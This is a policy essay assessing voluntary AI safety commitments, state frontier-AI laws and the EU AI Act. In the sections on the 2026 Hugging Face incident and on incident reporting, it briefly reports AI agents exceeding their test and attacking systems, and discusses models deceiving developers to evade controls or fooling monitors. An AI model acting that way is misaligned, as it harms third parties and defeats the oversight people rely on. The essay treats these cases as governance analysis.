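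- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and support training for students and workers.

Only the last commitment mentions workers, and it addresses their need for training but includes no duty for developers to explain themselves to them. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence on each indicator in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

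The mean score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. The means for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Mean score | Detail behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking audio and images | 92% | Eight companies made no such models and got full marks automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
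| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Eight companies supported training for students and workers |
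| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The mean score for model weights is 17% if Palantir, a software company that does not develop frontier models, counts as zero. The study's detailed tables instead give Palantir full marks because the promise hardly applies to it, which raises the mean to 23%.

### How did Meta score 75% for sharing information?

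Information sharing has four indicators, and Meta earned three of the four points.

1. Does the company share information with other companies? Meta got the point because it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.
2. Does it share information with the government? Meta got no point. It sells services to federal agencies, but Wang and colleagues found no sign that it told the government anything non-public about its models' risks.
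3. Has it joined a forum for developing safety standards? Meta got the point for belonging to the Forum and to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies belonged to the consortium, so all 16 got this point.
4. Does a forum it belongs to share information about risks? Meta got the point, again because of the Forum.

All three points therefore came from Meta's membership of the Forum, and Wang and colleagues could award them without finding any warning that Meta had sent. The Forum announced its formal information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the study's cut-off date. Members may have exchanged information less formally before then, but a score of 75% is weak evidence that they did.

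Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues rejected this because they thought a company had to share more than it makes public. The White House's wording is unclear about who was right.

### What does a zero mean?

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Public reporting was the only commitment that required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly.

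This matters most for model weights. A company with excellent security has a good reason not to describe it in detail, because the description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators for weights, so some safe disclosure must be possible. Apple's score of 13% also needs some allowance, because Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

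Some of the scores are too generous. A company that made no audio or image models received four points for marking them, as many as Apple earned in total. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any reasonable step towards a vague promise, even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

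The overall percentage also counts all 30 indicators equally. Seven cover public reporting and only three cover model weights. A developer that left its weights unprotected would lose at most 10 percentage points, even though a stolen model could do far more harm than a public report that omits suitable uses.

A harder problem is that the study cannot show what companies would have done without the commitments. Frontier Model Forum members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. The Forum may have helped its members keep their commitments, but four of the six founded it in the same month they signed them, so they may already have cared about the issues the commitments covered or been able to afford large safety teams.

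Some of the evidence predates the promise. Meta earned two points under the last commitment, one for a partnership on AI and climate change and one for a free deep learning course built with Georgia Tech. The sources cited for both date from 2022, the year before Meta signed. Meta did support education for students and workers, as it promised, but the promise cannot have caused a course that already existed. To measure a commitment's effect, researchers would need to record what companies were doing beforehand and then compare how signatories and similar non-signatories changed, but nobody did this in 2023.

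### Did the next round of promises go better?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to develop safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and managing the most severe risks from their models. A typical framework describes dangerous capabilities to look for and what the company will do if a model has them.

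By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria that they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

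Comparing a young industry with nuclear power may seem harsh, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest for governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks them, where copying the best practices would earn 75% and the median was 20%. Closing that gap does not require a scientific breakthrough, since other industries have had executives in charge of risk and internal auditors for decades. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

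A low score here usually means that the company promised very little, not that it broke a promise. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". Such wording is hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to a company's own staff than to outsiders trying to hold it to account.

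One failure is fairly clear. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu, both signed the commitments in Seoul, but neither had published a framework two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Either company might have an unpublished framework, but outsiders could not use it.

### Are the leading companies improving?

The Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026 covers more ground than either of the other assessments. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They relied mostly on public documents, news reports and test results, and also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged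 their grades. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, as at an American university.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C or C+ (the index gives both) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
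| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

These grades measure how responsibly companies behave, not whether they keep their commitments, so Anthropic's C+ does not indicate a decline from the 80% that Wang and colleagues gave it.

According to the index, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises in earlier safety frameworks to stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous to handle safely. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. One of the experts thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

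A company can defend a promise to pause only if its competitors do, because if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But if four companies each make this promise, none has to pause first, so all four can carry on without breaking it. An outsider trying to enforce one company's promise would also need to know what the other three were doing internally.

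Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, according to the institute. Voluntary policies like these give other people little security because a company is entitled to change them.

### How far can anyone grade a company from its documents?

All three assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It did not grade how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had made each commitment but did not assess its quality, and they warn that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does.

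A company that writes well about safety can therefore outscore one that is safer but says less. OpenAI's systems met many of the criteria on paper in June. A grade based on published policies could not have revealed that its staff let a suspicious test continue after an alert that same month, or that the agents went on to attack Hugging Face in July.

The graders also have their own opinions. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger regulation, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably object to these two indicators, though they probably make little difference to the ranking. The institute also took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI, so the agreement between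 the two assessments is weaker confirmation than it seems.

None of the institute's 37 indicators measures effects on pay or employment. Three deal with whistleblowing, which helps a developer's own staff. A clerk whose employer has bought a model from a company graded C+ can learn almost nothing about their own job prospects from that grade.

Despite these weaknesses, the assessments agree that practices vary greatly between companies, that the promises are often too vague to enforce, and that even the leading companies fail to do things that one of their competitors already does. These findings do not depend on exact scores.

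### What did six companies sign in September 2026?

The most prominent new promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed commitments in 2023, were not among the signatories.

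The accord runs to two pages, one of them for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of oversight:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
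- **An internal checking team.** This team confirms that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This organisation assesses independently whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The arrangement is sensible, and banks have something similar. It responds to the break-ins disclosed that summer, which involved models from four of the six signatories. It would also fill the gaps in governance that Stelling and colleagues found. If a monitor raised an alert like OpenAI's in June and nobody acted on it, the checking team should notice, and the auditor should notice if the checking team missed it.

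The accord originally had no dates. In early December, the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, with SpaceX appearing in place of xAI:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
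| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check on progress |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on December 31 and receive the first findings in 2028 without missing a deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, on terms each company negotiated for itself, so they may be able to meet the auditing deadline by keeping their current arrangements.

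### To whom would the companies answer?

Under the accord, staff and auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the board is responsible for fixing problems. The passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* mention the public only as people whose trust the companies want to build.

The press accounts of the accord describe:

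- no duty to publish what the auditors find
- no duty to tell other companies or victims about an incident, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices
- no role for workers or unions, either in choosing auditors or in receiving their reports
- no penalty for a company that breaks its word.

Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Ten days later, his task force told companies to report security incidents, but in a separate announcement.

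In Bovens's terms, the accord strengthens an internal forum, which is useful because a board that hears about a problem can dismiss the people responsible. But the directors also have to keep investors satisfied, and nobody outside the companies can read the reports they receive or ask why they did not act on them.

### Precise, targeted and verifiable?

Wang and colleagues recommend that a voluntary commitment be precise about its goal and what would count as achieving it, be targeted at companies whose business it fits, and be verifiable by the public.

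The 2023 commitments did badly on all three. It was unclear how much work would count as "protecting children". Palantir, which developed no frontier models, made the same eight promises as OpenAI, which mainly developed such models. The commitments also covered only future models more powerful than the best existing ones. For companies that signed in July 2023, this meant the best in the industry, but for those that signed in September, the White House changed it to the company's own best model. A July signatory could therefore have released a large new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without the promises applying to it.

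The 2026 accord is more precise in some places than in others. Anybody can tell whether a company has hired an auditor and whether it has missed the December dates. It is much harder to tell whether internal controls are "robust" or what makes an auditor independent. Anthropic and its critics could disagree in good faith about whether a consulting firm is independent if the developer pays it and it also earns money by installing AI for businesses.

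It is better targeted than the 2023 commitments. The four layers are meant for companies that train and deploy frontier models, and five of the six signatories are best known for doing so. The sixth, Nvidia, also trains models but makes most of its money from chips. The absence of Amazon and Microsoft is a bigger problem than the inclusion of Nvidia.

Public verification is the accord's main weakness. Companies are due to announce their roadmaps, so outsiders should be able to check that those exist. But they will not be able to check whether the controls work unless a company chooses to publish its auditor's report. In this respect the accord is a step back from the 2023 commitments, which included promises to report publicly on each major model and to work towards sharing information about risks. The accord does not cancel those promises, but it does nothing to revive them.

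### A testing framework that the public cannot read

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which set up the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, also called for voluntary testing and review of "covered frontier models" before their release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI 17 months earlier.

The administration completed the framework for these reviews in August 2026 but withheld it from the public. A coalition has since written to ask for its release.

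Developers have presumably seen rules that the public has not, since they cannot take part in a review without knowing its terms. If a developer announces that a model has been through federal testing, a hospital considering buying it cannot find out what the testers looked for, whether a model can fail, or whether a developer may release a model that fails.

The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but the framework could leave them out and still explain which models it covers, who tests them, how long the tests take and what happens after a bad result. MLCommons already publishes the rules for grading chatbots while keeping its official prompts secret. An attacker probably wouldn't benefit from knowing whether a developer has to delay a release.

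Openness about the rules matters more in a voluntary scheme than in a compulsory one. Nobody can force a company to take part, so the main pressure on it is the embarrassment of refusing or failing. The public cannot apply that pressure without knowing the rules.

### What is the case for voluntary measures?

The vice president's remarks at the signing suggested that the Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,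 summarized its terms less kindly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Speed is the best argument for voluntary commitments. OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, and six companies signed the accord ten weeks later. Congress rarely moves that fast. The bill to protect AI whistleblowers had supporters from both parties but was still in committee more than a year after its introduction. If models are changing every few months, a modest promise now may prevent more harm than a strict law in three years. However, the accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing, and it may be much longer before an auditor finds anything.

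Voluntary commitments also allow flexibility, which matters because nobody yet knows the best way to oversee a frontier developer. Anthropic has given one evaluator broad access, while OpenAI has given four evaluators narrower tasks. A law written in 2024 might have required a single method, possibly the wrong one. Wang and colleagues add that companies making voluntary commitments can have goals other than reducing their legal risk. But a company can also use this flexibility to loosen a promise when it becomes expensive, as four developers did with their promises to pause.

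Voluntary commitments can also cover companies in different countries more easily than laws can. Companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the same text in Seoul, which no single legislature could have imposed on all of them. More recently, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others agreed to ten principles for "responsible development" after a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the negotiations took about two months. But companies agree more easily when a commitment requires little of them, and the two Seoul signatories without published frameworks come from different continents.

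Voluntary commitments may also outlast a change of government. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, but nobody cancelled the 2023 commitments. They can also be a starting point for legislation, since California and the European Union now refer to safety frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. Regulation does not guarantee good behaviour either. Mistral is based in the EU, which has the most extensive AI law of any Western jurisdiction, and it came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. But Mistral is only one company, and the EU had barely begun to enforce its rules on the most capable models.

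On balance, the evidence supports a limited role for voluntary commitments. Companies keep many of their promises, especially when the promised actions are cheap, help to sell the product or were already under way. For example, every company in Wang and colleagues' study described its models' capabilities, which helps to sell them. Companies have done much worse on promises that are expensive, hard for outsiders to observe or likely to slow them down, which are also the promises that matter most to people outside the company.

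Adding a progress report to the accord would be a small change that made it much easier to judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they have done on each part of it and what they changed as a result. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027. The companies could do this without a new law or the White House's permission. Anthropic has already kept a web page that lists its commitments beside the steps it has taken to meet them. Wang and colleagues recommend the page as a model for other companies, though Anthropic wrote the entries itself.

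## What can laws and courts require that promises cannot?

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack on terms that OpenAI had agreed to. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need OpenAI's agreement to investigate. He announced an investigation in August and on 29 September served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state can go to court if a company ignores a subpoena.

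A law can also make a company's promises legally binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine a company that breaks its framework. The company can still rewrite the framework, as four developers did with their promises to pause, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### How do the four sets of rules compare?

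The laws in California, New York and Illinois share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The EU's AI Act regulates all general-purpose models, with extra safety duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The act is binding. Developers can show that they comply by signing its Code of Practice, a voluntary set of detailed measures. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

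| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025, later amended; takes effect January 2027 | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027, but frameworks and audits start in 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | Developers offering models with systemic risk in the EU |
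| What the public sees | Safety framework; a report on each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed to manage risk |
| What only officials see | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | As in California | As in California | Full safety framework, model reports and incident reports |
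| Reportable incidents | Injury or death from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophes; some dangerous deception of the developer | As in California | As in California | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Recipient and deadline | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general, 72 hours | European AI Office, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
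| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly | No compliance audit, but the Code requires outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1 million every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. A fine of 3% on those nine months' revenue alone would be roughly $1 billion.

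Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An earlier draft of SB 53 also included yearly audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted material, though the developer may restrict this to its own premises and forbid note-taking.

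The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, and does not have to certify that the company's models are safe. This avoids much of Cotra's objection that claims about overall risk are too vague to audit.

### How much of this reaches the public?

A hospital in California can read a developer's framework, its summary of the catastrophic risks it assessed before releasing a model, and its account of how much outside evaluators were involved. It cannot read reports of later incidents, because SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts them from the state's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so the hospital will not learn which companies had incidents. Illinois will begin similar reports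 in 2029.

Anyone can report an incident to the California office. The act requires the office to review reports from developers but only permits it to review reports from the public.

In Illinois, even officials receive the audit report with the developer's redactions, and the act gives them no clear right to a complete copy. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can.

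The Code has developers send the EU's AI Office their full frameworks and a detailed report on each model, which is more than the states receive. The European public is entitled to less of this information than Californians are, but Europeans can also read any framework that a company publishes for California.

### Why didn't the Hugging Face attack count?

On 10 August, a state official told a California Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had predicted this difficulty in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. All three states define a critical safety incident using the same four categories, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to catastrophe.

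The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's agents may have met the first two conditions, since the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet because the attack caused little financial damage and no injuries.

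Even if the attack had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to provide little more than the date, the reason it qualified and a "short and plain statement". Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often need a detailed account to work out whether an event involved deception or a greater risk, but the states ask companies to settle those questions before they have to report anything.

The EU's Code is broader than California's law and lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that a developer should report within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI signed the Code, so the attack was plausibly reportable under it, though not under California's law. The Code's rules are less clear about the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

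OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Arnold and Llerena recommend that states require companies to report unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and failures of safety or security, even when nobody is hurt. A company still dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and the details later. They also want agencies to have the power to update the definitions and investigate.

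### What should developers disclose about internal use?

SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a model, but the developer may use it internally long before then. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. California officials normally receive a summary of risks from internal use every three months, so they might not have heard about such a model until after the public did. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a report each time a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, with an argument for why this is safe.

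Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest what developers should explain:

- **Capabilities.** How the internal models differ from the public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the computing power for running models they use.
- **Use.** Which tasks the models do, how long they work without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
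- **Safeguards.** How the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors.
- **Governance.** Who has access, which uses the company prohibits, and what it will do if a model behaves worryingly.

Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Figures on computing power could reveal a company's research strategy or an unannounced training run. They could also speed up a race, because a rival that sees a company shift computing power to internal research may feel it has to do the same. Attackers or a misaligned model could use details of safeguards to avoid detection.

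Both papers would therefore give regulators more information than the public. Charnock and colleagues propose public summaries, short delays before publication, and confidential reports for the most sensitive details. Maheshwari and colleagues would mostly reserve information about insider threats for regulators. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer may still suffer if officials dislike what they read, but that is a weak reason to withhold the information from them.

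Developers already volunteer some information about their models' risks. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its forthcoming model Astra after finding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. If the law required developers to report such findings, officials would not have to depend on their willingness to disclose them.

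### What has Congress done?

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and the push for mandatory safety reviews stalled in September 2026 when opponents blocked it in the Senate. Federal reviews of new models remain voluntary.

Congress has not overridden the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override one, and SB 53 provides that it gives way to federal law where Congress does so.

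Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, Illinois would lose its audits. Without such a bar, Illinois will let developers comply by following equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules also require independent audits.

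Federal officials can use older powers in the meantime. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

### What must the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs show?

Courts can hold a company to account without any law written for AI. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, who include the province of British Columbia, say that it should have warned the police about the shooter's account. In general terms, a claim of negligence has four parts:

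1. OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care.
2. It failed to take reasonable care.
3. The shooting would probably not have happened otherwise.
4. The plaintiffs suffered harm for which a court can award compensation.

The duty is hard to establish because courts seldom make one party responsible for another's crime. In one exception, the 1976 case *Tarasoff*, California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a chatbot company is not a therapist, and a user may not name a victim. Canadian courts ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable and whether the relationship was close enough, and then whether there are policy reasons against a duty. OpenAI could argue that such a duty would push companies to report many harmless users to the police.

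The allegation that leaders overruled staff who wanted to call the police matters mainly to whether OpenAI took reasonable care. If it is true, OpenAI can hardly argue that nobody saw the danger, though it could still argue that the evidence did not meet a sensible threshold for reporting. Causation may be harder to prove. OpenAI banned the account months before the attack, and the plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that the police, if warned then, would probably have prevented it.

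The plaintiffs can learn something even if they lose, because before a trial each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. British Columbia obtained the shooter's chat logs this way after OpenAI had refused to share them. Plaintiffs can also ask who made the decision, what staff wrote to whoever made it, what the company's rules said at the time and how the company treated similar accounts.

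Judges can protect trade secrets, and a company can usually withhold its lawyers' confidential advice. In British Columbia, the parties generally have to keep confidential what they obtain before trial, unless it comes out in open court. If OpenAI settled before that happened, the public might never see the internal messages.

Some legislators want to limit developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that caused such harm through carelessness could then avoid paying its victims because it had published those two documents. SB 315, which Illinois enacted instead, leaves existing rights to sue in place.

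### Are binding rules worth the trouble?

Despite the common objection that AI changes too fast for legislation, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because such rules do not tell companies which technical methods to use. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that acting early risks entrenching bad policy while waiting risks serious harm. The law is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later.

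Less than seven months after SB 53 took effect, its definition of an incident did not cover the year's most prominent AI security failure. California's technology department will recommend changes every year to the definitions of covered models and developers, but not to the definition of an incident, and only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. An agency with limited power to amend the definitions could respond faster.

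The state laws place little burden on small firms, so the claim that they crush such firms is weak. They do not cover start-ups that build products on someone else's model. A developer that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million has to publish only basic information about the model and report critical incidents, and the sections on civil penalties in California and Illinois apply only to large developers. If anything, this is too lenient, because a company can train a dangerous model before it has much revenue. An audit could still favour the biggest companies, since a $2 million fee would be 0.4% of revenue for a developer just over the threshold but a negligible share for OpenAI.

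The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A developer can therefore meet its duty with a framework full of phrases such as "may consider". Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that narrow disclosure rules are useful because they leave companies room to experiment while experts still disagree about standards. But disclosure helps only if somebody checks it. At the August hearing, the privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Illinois's audits should help with compliance, but they should not be expected to fix weak promises.

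The most serious objection to legal duties is that they discourage candour. If a company has to report the dangers its own assessments reveal, it has a reason to assess less. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set a minimum standard for the assessments, so that skipping them is also a violation. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and protect confidential information.

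Legislators could go further and protect companies that report promptly. If a developer finds that it broke its own framework and tells the state within the deadline, the state could waive the fine unless the breach was deliberate or repeated. Concealment would still carry the full penalty. Victims should still be able to sue, because they did not agree to give up compensation in exchange for the report. Neither California nor Illinois offers this protection. Their laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but a report may still lead to a penalty for the breach it describes.

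### Do workers get a right or a remedy?

The three state laws give workers at companies that adopt AI no specific right to information and no remedy. The catastrophes they cover do not include job losses, lower pay or unfair dismissal by software. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, and Illinois's act expressly denies private citizens a right to sue over violations. A developer's own safety staff, by contrast, have whistleblower protection.

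SB 53 mentions unions once, reserving three of 14 seats on a consortium for representatives of "impacted workforce labor organizations". The consortium is meant to plan a public computing cluster for researchers. It depends on funding from the legislature and dissolves when it delivers its report.

European workers are entitled to more information, but mainly from their employers. A different part of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them, such as software that allocates tasks or monitors performance. Workers can also ask for an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay the rules for these systems until December 2027.

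Even European workers have few legal rights against the developer of an AI model. A firm that builds products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the EU's AI Act, but the act gives unions no equivalent right. If a clerk's employer bought software built on such a model and used it to grade her work, she would eventually have the right to ask the employer to explain a bad grade, but not to ask the developer how often the model makes that kind of mistake.
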